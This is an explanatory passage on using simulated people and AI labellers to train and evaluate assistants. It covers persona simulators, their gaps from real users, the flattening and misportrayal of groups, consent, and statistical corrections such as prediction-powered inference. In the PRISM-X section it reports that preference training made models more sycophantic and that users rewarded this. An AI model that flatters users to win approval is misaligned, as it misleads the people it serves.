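Suh and colleagues built on a 2019 study by Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and others that used the video game Overcooked, in which two players prepare meals together in a cramped kitchen and have to stay out of each other's way. Agents that learn by playing with each other can develop conventions that fail when a person replaces one of them. The researchers instead trained an agent with a partner that imitated recorded human play, and this agent coordinated better with real people.

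Later work on Overcooked gave more support to domain randomisation. In 2021, DJ Strouse and others trained an agent without human data, using simulated partners that ranged from clumsy to skilled. It did better with real people than an agent trained with an imitation of human play. Variety alone may be enough in Overcooked because a partner has only a few possible moves, far fewer than the number of messages a person could write to a chatbot.

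In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger task, helping a person build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person does. Both gain a point for every correct block either one places or removes, and lose a point for every wrong one. Researchers call this setup an assistance game. It resembles the scheme of rewarding a model for fulfilling any desire, because the reward depends on the particular person's plan, which could be any of more than 10^400.

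The assistant needs a simulated person to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build as efficiently as possible, three imitated recordings of real players, and three combined imitation with planning. The recordings came from just five people, who built 18 houses between them.

The efficient simulated builders finished 99 to 100% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people, but predicted real people's next moves poorly. The best pure imitator predicted moves well but finished only 41%, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning to that imitator raised completion to 75% and made its predictions only slightly worse. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with efficient builders did worst, and those trained with planning imitators generally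 did best.

Sixteen people then tried one of the best assistants, building houses that it hadn't seen in training. Each participant built the same house alone, with the trained assistant, with a supervised assistant and with an expert human player, in random order. Participants rated the trained assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the supervised one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the trained assistant than when they built alone. If the trained assistant made a wall too tall and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it could infer the right height and remove the others.

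The trial supports the method as a whole, but it can't show how much the human recordings contributed, because no participant played with an assistant trained on efficient builders. It does show that a model with fixed weights can infer and follow goals that are new to it while working with real people. The goals were new only in a limited sense, since every plan was for a house and stayed the same until the participant finished building.

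## Simulated people compared with the people they stand for

The trials with real users show whether an assistant trained on simulated people works for real ones, but not what the simulations get wrong. To find these errors, researchers give people and their simulations the same task and compare the results. PRISM-X is the fullest such comparison for preference data, because each simulated participant stands for a particular person who did the same experiment.

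### Four models judged by people

Kirk and colleagues had the 530 returning PRISM participants, who came from 52 countries, compare four versions of Llama. The first was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, and the second had extra DPO training on PRISM's pooled ratings. The third was personalised. It was trained on the same ratings but also received ten learned vectors for each user, placed before the prompt like ten extra words. Each user's vectors are a weighted mix of a shared set, much as reward factorisation uses a weighted mix of base scores. The fourth had no extra training but received a text description of the user, based either on demographic details alone or on those details plus a GPT-4o summary of the user's PRISM data.

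Participants talked to the models about anything they liked, about their values, about something controversial and about their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they typed an opening message and picked the best of four replies without knowing which model wrote which. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before rating and ranking them.

| Model | Favourite opening reply | Rating out of 100, compared with ordinary Llama | Weekly price people would pay, compared with ordinary Llama |
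|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM's ratings, and telling the model which participant gave each rating added only about 1.5 points. The participants' stated wishes had changed little in two years, so outdated ratings probably don't explain the small gain. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences. A pooled model can also learn what users who ask a certain kind of question tend to prefer, which already gives it some personalisation.

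The version with a description did badly largely because its replies were short. They averaged 262 characters, against 355 for the two trained models, and the odds that a participant would choose a reply rose 57% with each extra 100 characters. After an adjustment for length, this version no longer ranked significantly below ordinary Llama, while the personalised model still ranked above it.

Training on human ratings also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on an AI grader's ten-point scale, and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to both behaviors. Among replies of equal length, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, though the increase for an extra point of specificity was more than twice as large. A perfectly accurate simulation of these people would therefore also rate sycophantic replies higher.

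### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and the person's own written descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave, which is more than most personas contain. In one version, GPT-4o read and ranked the person's four conversations. In the other, it held four conversations of its own and ranked those.

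| Measure | People | GPT-4o, ranking the person's conversations | GPT-4o, ranking its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the models' overall popularity among people | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Identified the person's favourite model (chance: 25%) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the person's full ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
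| Ranked the model in the last position best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The figures for people's agreement with themselves compare each person's ranking with the ratings the same person gave to the same conversations. Kendall's tau is based on how many of the six pairs of models are in the same order in two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. GPT-4o's scores of 0.22 and 0.11 mean it ordered about 61% and 56% of pairs as the person did, while people agreed with themselves on about 79%.

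Most of the 1,855 individual rankings were wrong, but there were enough of them for the overall ranking to come out almost right. If GPT-4o's judgements match people's preferences even slightly better than chance, its mistakes about individuals mostly cancel when many judgements are combined. The correlation also covers only four models. When GPT-4o ranked people's own conversations, it put pooled training ahead of personalised training, reversing the result of the closest comparison in the experiment.

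GPT-4o had a profile of each participant, but its 32.3% is about what it would have scored by naming the personalised model every time. The odds in the human rankings imply that participants ranked that model first in about a third of trials.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on how accurate people think political headlines are. Language models could match the human results on whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not reliably on its size or how much it varied between groups.

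The simulated people strongly preferred whichever model came first, a bias that real people barely share. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so the bias didn't favour any one model overall, but it still made individual judgements less accurate.

GPT-4o's simulated participants often discussed familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, but only real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. The simulated participants also resembled one another much more than real people did, most of all when discussing their emotional wellbeing. They wrote polished messages, repeated phrases from their profiles, and scored 3.4 out of 10 for flattering the assistant, compared with 1.2 for real people.

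When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, but when a simulated user did so, it flattered less. A developer who used these simulated users to check whether a chatbot and its users make each other more flattering could therefore get the wrong answer.

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, only a simple role-playing prompt. Later studies cover newer models and models trained specifically to simulate people.

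### Customers who are too easy to serve

In tau-bench, a test for AI agents, a language model normally plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

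They combined six scores into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. Four scores concern behaviour, one the agent's success rate, and one the ratings that customers give afterwards. If people do something with frequency h and the simulator does it with frequency m, the behaviour score is

100 × 2 × min(h, m) / (h + m)

For example, 29% of people's messages were short but only 1% of GPT-4o's were, a gap that scores about 7 out of 100. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, the index averaged 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0.

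Simulated customers often give a full name, email address, order number and date at once, whereas a real customer might open by asking for help with a return and giving a first name. The simulated customers were also more polite and less likely to blame the agent. These differences made the job easier for the agent, which succeeded in as many as 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people.

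Simulated customers also gave overly generous ratings. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length. The benchmark's own scripted check wasn't a good substitute for people's judgements either. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

The four simulators trained to imitate people did worse than most general models, scoring 47 to 67 on the index. This seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, who found that a simulator trained on real messages produced the better writing assistant. The tasks probably explain the difference. A simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions about an order, which small specialised models do poorly. For example, the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained sometimes introduced itself as the customer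 service agent.

Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini about its faults as a simulator, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Zhou and colleagues gave the human participants in this study a customer's goal and rules for playing the part, so they were role-playing, as the simulators were. A real customer who could lose the price of a flight might behave differently from both.

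### Missing and invented behaviour

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from WildChat, 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing, instead of role-playing participants. The researchers gave each user's goal to 24 simulators. A language model then described how every real and simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, reacted to answers and provided background. A program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

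They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Real users scored 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing when compared with other real users who had similar goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coding score of any simulator, 0.25, and scored 0.47 on writing. The specialised simulator from Naous and colleagues had the best writing score, 0.41, but its training data overlapped with the test.

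A simulator can leave out things people do or add things they don't, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both on coding tasks. It reproduced some useful behaviour, such as rejecting a proposed solution and asking for another, but not the terse, businesslike messages that many people write. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that were rare among real users.

Many of the simulators were much closer to one another than to people, and 30% of simulator pairs had a divergence below 0.10. Getting the same result with three simulators is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because all three may have the same faults. Mixing simulators that behave differently can slightly reduce the divergence from people. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered it from 0.25 to 0.23.

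These measurements concern how people talk to an assistant. Two users who write equally terse messages may want different answers, so a simulator could match the distribution of users' behaviour and still get their preferences wrong.

### Predicting one annotator

A record of someone's past choices should reveal more about their preferences than a description does. *PERSONAJUDGE* tested this with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgements about which of two responses was more helpful or less harmful. They could also answer that they had no preference. The AI labeller predicted an annotator's new judgements from up to eight earlier ones.

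Without any examples, the labeller matched the annotator's answer 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, compared with a third for random guessing. The best reliable setup used eight examples and the annotator's spoken explanations, and reached 58% on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness. Collecting the explanations took about five times as long as recording clicks and reading times, but the explanations improved predictions, while the click data often made them worse.

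Some of the improvement was specific to the individual. Predictions were 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate with examples from the annotator being predicted than with examples from somebody else. But *PERSONAJUDGE* did not significantly outperform the much simpler method of always predicting whichever of the three answers that annotator gives most often.

The annotators who disagreed most with the others were harder to predict, as were those who often had no preference about helpfulness. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, which happened on 20 to 23% of items, the labeller predicted their judgement correctly about 36% of the time, only slightly more often than random guessing would. These judgements matter most for personalised training, since a pooled model already represents the majority. The annotators didn't repeat any judgements, so the highest accuracy a labeller could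 have reached is unknown.

### Why the answers narrow

Much of this uniformity comes from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers to questions about opinions, morals, money and other subjects. They asked 45 models to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. The score is

100 × (1 − error of the model's prediction / error of predicting equal shares)

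If 80% of people answer yes and a model predicts 95%, the prediction is 15 points off. A guess of 50% would be 30 points off, so the model has half the error of that guess and scores 50. Hu and colleagues calculate the score similarly, but divide the model's error by the average error, over a whole dataset, of predicting equal shares for every answer. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than predicting equal shares.

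Hu and colleagues then compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions tuning made predictions worse. For a yes-or-no question, tuning would stop helping at a split of roughly 76% to 24%.

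This makes sense given what each stage of training rewards. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. If 60% of those people support a policy and 40% oppose it, the model predicts best by giving the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Preference training rewards the answer that people like more. If labellers also prefer the supportive answer 60% of the time, the reward model scores it about 0.41 higher than the opposing one. With the penalty β at 0.25, the formula used earlier for sycophancy implies that an optimally trained model would support the policy 88% of the time. The opposing answer's share falls from 40% to 12%, even though the labels were accurate.

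Untuned models are not necessarily the better choice for simulators. Hu and colleagues estimate that better instruction-following raised scores by 6.5 points on average, while narrower answers lowered them by 1.7. They read untuned models' predictions directly from the models' probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages. A tuned model that can report that 40% of people disagree may still rarely disagree when it plays one person at a time.

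In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) suggest combining an untuned model, which writes several possible messages, with a tuned model, which picks one without rewriting it. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and variety in their tests on five collections of conversations.

Short personas also make simulated people more alike, because the labeller usually fills in whatever a persona leaves out with the same default. A thousand simulated people can differ in age, religion and job but all prefer answers of the same length.

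Researchers often don't check whether their simulated people vary enough. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 social simulations and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did found that the simulated people's behaviour varied less than real people's.

### Misportraying and flattening groups

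When a persona names a social group, the labeller may use outsiders' views of that group to supply details the persona leaves out. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected answers from members of the group and from outsiders imitating a member. They then had four language models answer as a member and measured whether the models' answers were more similar to the members' or the outsiders'.

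One question was what it is like to have a given identity in the United States today. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The models' answers for women and members of Generation Z had a similar problem on political questions. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

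Wang and colleagues explain that authors rarely state their identity when they write, so a text that mentions a group may well have been written by an outsider. White people, for example, seldom describe themselves as White, so other people write much of the text that calls them White. In line with this explanation, giving the model a name common among Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" often brought its answers closer to the group's own.

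They also found that the models' answers varied less than those of real group members for nearly every model, identity and measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible answer categories. Models often repeated that non-binary people have difficulty with others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they". When the sampling temperature was raised, the answers became nonsensical before they became as varied as people's.

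The study used models from 2023, but Wang and colleagues argue that the problems will persist because models learn to produce the most likely text. That seems a poor explanation of flattening, since a model that predicts text perfectly would reproduce uncommon opinions as often as people express them. Kang and colleagues instead attribute flattening to later training, which fits the results from Hu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' explanation of misportrayal is stronger, because even a model that perfectly predicts what people write about a group may not predict what its members think.

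Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in tasks closer to ordinary preference labelling, such as judging whether a message was offensive, because identity made little difference to the answers. The risk is greater for questions on which groups differ. Hu and colleagues used questions chosen for such differences and found that predictions were 9.9 points worse when the model answered for people with a particular level of religious practice than when it answered for the whole population. Predictions for people of a particular gender were only 1.2 points worse.

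### How a minority preference disappears

These errors can reach a trained model. Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 users are religious. When someone has died, 150 of the religious users want an answer that offers religious comfort. The other 850 users, including 50 religious ones, prefer a secular answer. The developer simulates all 1,000 users with accurate but short personas. The AI labeller defaults to the secular answer for most personas and chooses religious comfort for only 60 of the religious ones.

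The developer trains a pooled model and a personalised model whose input includes whether the user is religious. The table compares their results with those of models trained on real people's labels.

| Result | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Religious users who choose religious comfort | 150 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Pooled model's answer to a religious user | Secular | Secular |
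| Personalised model's answer to a religious user | Religious | Secular |
| Real religious users who prefer the personalised model's answer | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 |

Pooled training loses the minority preference whether the labels come from people or simulations, so simulation does no additional harm there. But personalised training would have served most religious users if they had supplied the labels. With simulated labels, the model learns that religious users usually want a secular answer, and using ten times as many personas would only make it more confident in that error.

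If the developer tests the personalised model on the same simulated users, 140 of the 200 religious personas will approve of its answers, but only 50 of the 200 real people would. The test would also fail to detect the opposite mistake. A labeller that relies on a stereotype might choose religious comfort for all 200 personas, and the test would then show that all of them were satisfied, although 50 of the real people would dislike the answer.

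The loss can continue even if the developer later returns to human labels, because the trained model usually generates the responses that people choose between in the next round. If those responses rarely include religious comfort, the 150 people who want it will seldom be able to choose it.

A scripted teacher avoids this problem because the experimenter sets its preferences directly, but it provides no evidence of how many real people share them.

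### Consent and representation

More accurate simulators could fix many of these errors, but replacing people would still raise an ethical objection. A simulated person can't agree to take part, refuse a question, or object to what a developer does with the answers. The people it stands for may never learn that it answered for them. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing human participation could deprive marginalised communities of chances to shape decisions that affect them.

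Wang and colleagues connect the objection to a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. Researchers have put blindfolds on sighted people instead of studying blind people. Carers and relatives of autistic people have often argued for medical treatment, while many autistic people have wanted accommodation and less stigma. A simulation trained on what carers and relatives wrote could repeat their views, and its results could be mistaken for a survey of autistic people.

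Simulating a particular person requires that person's data, so it raises a question of consent that inventing a persona does not. Kirk and colleagues obtained their participants' consent to link the new data to the old and paid them £12 an hour. They also asked how acceptable the participants found different ways of personalising a chatbot. Methods that rely on what people say or how they rate answers averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history averaged 52. The participants were judging personalisation, not simulation, but the gap suggests that people would rather be asked about their preferences than have them inferred.

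Real participants can also change what a study covers. The people in PRISM-X brought up abortion and immigration, but the simulated participants did not. A developer who relied on the simulation might never have learned that people wanted to discuss those subjects.

Ordinary human labelling doesn't give people much of a say either. The 40 contractors who helped build InstructGPT were paid to judge answers, and nobody had chosen them to represent the public. The objection to simulated people is therefore strongest when a developer uses them to claim that a group supports a decision, and weakest when they label something like whether a summary is accurate.

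One reply is that human samples are skewed too. About 63% of the PRISM-X participants were White, 60% had a university degree and only eight were Muslim. Human data therefore can't be assumed to be representative, but this doesn't show that simulated data is better, because models learn from text that is also skewed. A developer who adds answers from 1,000 simulated Muslims has many more labels but still has data from only eight real Muslims. The simulated answers can look precise even when they are wrong, whereas the uncertainty in a sample of eight is obvious. Developers can partly correct a skewed human sample by giving more weight to under-represented people, though with only eight people the result would be very uncertain.

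Another reply is that simulation can include people who are expensive to recruit or whom a study might harm. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, acknowledge this benefit in sensitive settings, alongside the risk of misrepresenting groups. The reply works well when developers are looking for faults. They can check how a chatbot responds to a simulated person in crisis before a real one uses it, and a dangerous answer is worth fixing even if the simulated user was unrealistic. Personas used this way don't need to name a social group. Wang and colleagues found that personas based on hobbies, pets and favourite meals produced at least as wide a range of answers from GPT-4 as personas based on social groups.

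The reply is much weaker when the purpose is to learn what hard-to-reach people want, because models often have little reliable information about them. Wang and colleagues point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet. In a well-known project, simulated people reproduced participants' answers to a large US survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) argues that such a result assumes the people belong to well-documented populations. The project also built its simulations from interviews with the participants, so the method can't replace reaching the people it simulates.

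## Using a little human data to correct simulated data

A developer who can reach a few hundred of the people a simulation represents can use their answers to measure its errors and correct for them. This helps when simulated labels are meant to replace human ones, but not with desires invented for variety, because there are no real people to check them against.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. A simulator labels 10,000 pairs of answers and favours A in 70% of them. People and the simulator then both label another 200 pairs, picked at random from the same source. On these, people favour A 58% of the time and the simulator 69%. The simulator overstates A's popularity by 11 points, so the developer subtracts 11 from 70 and gets 59%. In general,

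corrected estimate = simulated average over many cases + average of (human − simulated) over the small sample

This is called a rectified estimate, and the general method is prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applied it to several real tasks, where confidence intervals calculated from the uncorrected predictions missed the true value every time. In the example, the estimate from 10,000 simulated labels has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of only half a point, but it is about 11 points off. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that generating too many simulated answers gives false precision.

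The corrected estimate also equals 58% + (70% − 69%), so nearly all of it comes from the 200 human labels. The simulator contributes only the one-point adjustment, which accounts for those 200 pairs being slightly less favourable to A than usual.

The correction removes the simulator's average bias however bad the simulator is, but it saves human labels only if the simulator is usually right about individual pairs. Suppose people and the simulator disagree on 25% of pairs. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

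√((0.25 − 0.11²) / 200 + (0.70 × 0.30) / 10,000) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would do equally well. If people and the simulator disagree on only 13% of pairs, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, which would otherwise take about 400 human labels. Simulating ten million pairs would barely improve either figure, because the second term is already tiny.

With a worse simulator, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a way to avoid this by choosing automatically how far to trust the simulator. The estimate becomes

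58% + λ × (70% − 69%)

where λ = 0 ignores the simulator and λ = 1 gives the plain correction. The best λ in the example is about 0.5 for the less accurate simulator and 0.8 for the more accurate one, and the 200 human labels are then worth about 260 and 440. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by R², the share of the variation in human labels that the simulator explains. Here that is 23% and 55%.

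### A test on three survey questions

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) tested the correction on three questions from American surveys. For the first, about 8,500 people reported what they had eaten in the past day, to estimate their average calorie intake. The other two questions, one about standard of living and one about the Supreme Court, were each answered by 600 to 700 people. Four language models simulated the answers in four ways, and the researchers corrected each estimate with 100 real answers. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value. The last column shows how many extra human answers the tuned correction was worth, across the three questions.

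| How the model simulated people | No correction | Plain correction | Tuned correction | Precision gained by tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demographic details | 56% | 11% | 4% | 3–6% |
| From a persona based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | 1–14% |
| After fine-tuning on the survey's earlier answers | 35% | 7% | 3% | 1–3% |
| After fine-tuning on other opinion questions | 86% | 19% | 3% | 1–2% |

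Without correction, every method had an average error above 24%, the error of a crude baseline that used the previous day's food intake for the first question and random answers for the others. The plain correction greatly reduced the error, but the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone. The loss of precision was equivalent to losing 32 to 43 of those answers.

The tuned correction avoided that loss mostly by giving the simulators little weight. The average λ was 0.15 for the food question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The low errors in the fourth column therefore mainly reflect how well 100 people represent the rest. The largest gain in precision, 14%, was equivalent to adding only 14 people.

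Developers can also use human answers to fine-tune the simulator, but they can't use the same answers for the correction, because a model looks more accurate than it is on answers it was trained on. With 1,000 human answers to the food question, the error was lowest when Krsteski and colleagues used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. They recommend using all the answers for fine-tuning only if the aim is a good simulator, for example to ask it follow-up questions. The correction adjusts the estimate but doesn't change the simulated answers.

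### A limit on the savings

Better statistics can't get around this limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how many human labels an AI judge can save when it marks a model's answers as good or bad. They proved that with random samples and yes-or-no judgements, no unbiased method is more precise than the tuned correction. However many AI judgements a developer collects, n human labels are worth at most

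n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. If the judge is right no more often than the model it is judging, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half the human labels. This matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

A judge can be right most of the time and still barely reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time, and the judge is also right 90% of the time, passing half of the bad answers and failing an equal number of good ones. Then ρ² is about 0.2, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate at most as precise as 250 human labels would alone. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed at all.

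Dorner and colleagues calculated what share of human labels an AI judge could save on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. The share was below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. In principle, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

The same formula applies to preference comparisons. If a model wins about half its comparisons and the AI labeller errs equally often in each direction, the agreement rates from Google's comparison of human and AI labels imply that adding AI labels would make 200 human labels as informative as at most about 290 for summaries (78% agreement) and 235 for helpfulness (69%). However cheap the AI labels are, a developer who wanted an unbiased estimate would still need most of the human labels.

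### Choosing which comparisons people label

Developers who want training data rather than an estimate can save more by asking people only about the pairs the AI labeller probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in several rounds:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. Pairs on which the reward model strongly agrees with the label stay as they are.
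4. Where it strongly disagrees, the program flips the label automatically.
5. People label some of the pairs that are less clear, and the reward model trains again on the improved data.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human annotations. Language models trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled data.

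This method finds labels that don't fit the rest, so it may miss a consistent error, such as a preference for longer answers, because the reward model learns the error too. Xu and colleagues also have people check a few of the labels the reward model is most confident about, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a labeller that misunderstood the task, but probably not one biased on a small share of pairs.

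The labels people give to difficult pairs also can't be used directly in the rectified estimate, because people and the AI labeller disagree unusually often on those pairs and the correction would be wrong for the rest. A developer who wants both good training data and a reliable estimate of the remaining bias should have people label a separate random sample.

People also verified only a small part of the data for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 500,000 pairs out of tens of millions. These human labels guided the selection of training pairs. Adding 12 million pairs without this selection hardly improved the reward model, but a model trained on just 290,000 of the selected pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

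The right mix of human and AI labels also depends on the size of the budget. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tested a method for choosing which labels to collect, using budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI judgements. The method's benefit differed substantially even between budgets with the same ratio of human to AI labels.

### From an average to a reward model

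A reward model has to score each answer, so a correct average isn't enough to train one. In the earlier example of random and consistent errors, the human and AI labels were each right on 80% of 10,000 pairs. If the same model had written all the better answers, both sets of labels would give it an 80% win rate, and rectifying the estimate would not change it. Yet the AI labels were wrong on all 2,000 pairs in which the better answer was much shorter.

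Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, avoid this problem by correcting the training loss instead of the average label. Their version of DPO minimises

loss on the AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) over the small sample

This can correct a bias towards length because the loss depends on what is in the answers. Among 200 random pairs from the example, the better answer would be much shorter in about 40. People would prefer the shorter answer in about 32 of those and the AI labeller in none, so the correction would lower the reward for length. It can't correct a bias that doesn't appear in the small sample.

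Xia and colleagues tested this on summaries, using an AI labeller deliberately biased towards longer summaries and trusted labels for 20% of the data. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels produced summaries that beat the dataset's reference summaries 71.8% of the time. The corrected version won 74.6% of the time and DPO with only trusted labels won 81.6%, so the correction closed less than a third of the gap. Claude Haiku 5.5 both provided the trusted labels and judged the results, so the experiment tests the statistical correction but not how well the method recovers human preferences.

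Correcting the loss also adds noise to training. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that with a full correction, the number of human labels sets a minimum level of noise that more AI labels can't reduce. They propose correcting only partly. If the AI labels push a training step off course by B, and full correction would leave random error with variance V, the best weight on the corrected version is about

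B² / (B² + V)

If B² and V are both 0.01, the weight is one half and the expected squared error is 0.005, compared with 0.01 for full correction or none. With more human labels, V shrinks and the weight approaches 1. But the remaining bias mainly affects people whom the AI labels misrepresent, so partial correction could lower the average error while serving them worse than full correction would.

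### Whose preferences the correction misses

A single correction can make the average for a population accurate while leaving the estimate for every group in it wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 200 are religious, and 150 of those want religious comfort after a death. The simulator gives that preference to only 60 users, all religious. A perfect overall correction would add 9 percentage points, raising the share from 6% to the true 15%. But adding 9 points to each group gives 39% for religious users, whose true share is 75%, and 9% for the other users, whose true share is zero.

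When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to all the simulated answers about food, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined. It fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

The developer could correct each group separately, but small groups provide few human labels. A random sample of 100 users would include about 20 religious ones, and the corrected figure for them would have a standard error of about 11 points. About one in seven random samples of 200 users would include nobody from a group that makes up 1% of users. Even an accurate figure for religious users wouldn't identify the quarter of them who prefer a secular answer, so a personalised model needs labels from those users themselves.

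Matching published survey totals also doesn't show that any simulated person resembles a real one, because many different sets of simulated people can produce the same totals. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) generates a varied set of simulated people and weights them so that their combined answers match a real survey on some of its questions. It then uses the weighted group to predict the totals for the other questions, at a cost of about $0.80 per survey.

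Developers can instead collect human labels mainly from the people whom the simulator represents worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use three other language models to estimate how likely each AI label is to be wrong. Their program then requests true labels where they should help most, giving extra weight to people whose current labels are least accurate and to any group the developer chooses. Models trained with true labels for 20% of comparisons gained 75 to 86% of the average improvement that true labels for every comparison would have brought.

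These training tests used synthetic personas from the FSPO project instead of real people, so a language model also supplied the true labels. With real people, the three models that look for errors might all make the same mistakes as the labeller. Changing which people the program favoured made little difference after training. Ding and colleagues varied this in two datasets, and scores for the whole population, the worst-served tenth and the chosen group each moved by at most 0.13 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from finding wrong labels rather than from deciding whose labels to fix.

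All these corrections also go out of date when people's preferences change. If a developer keeps using an old human sample, the correction pulls the model towards what people wanted when they gave those labels. A new random sample would reveal a large change in the average. With 200 human labels in each sample, a fall in A's popularity from 58% to 48% would be about twice the standard error of the difference, so the developer could only just detect it.
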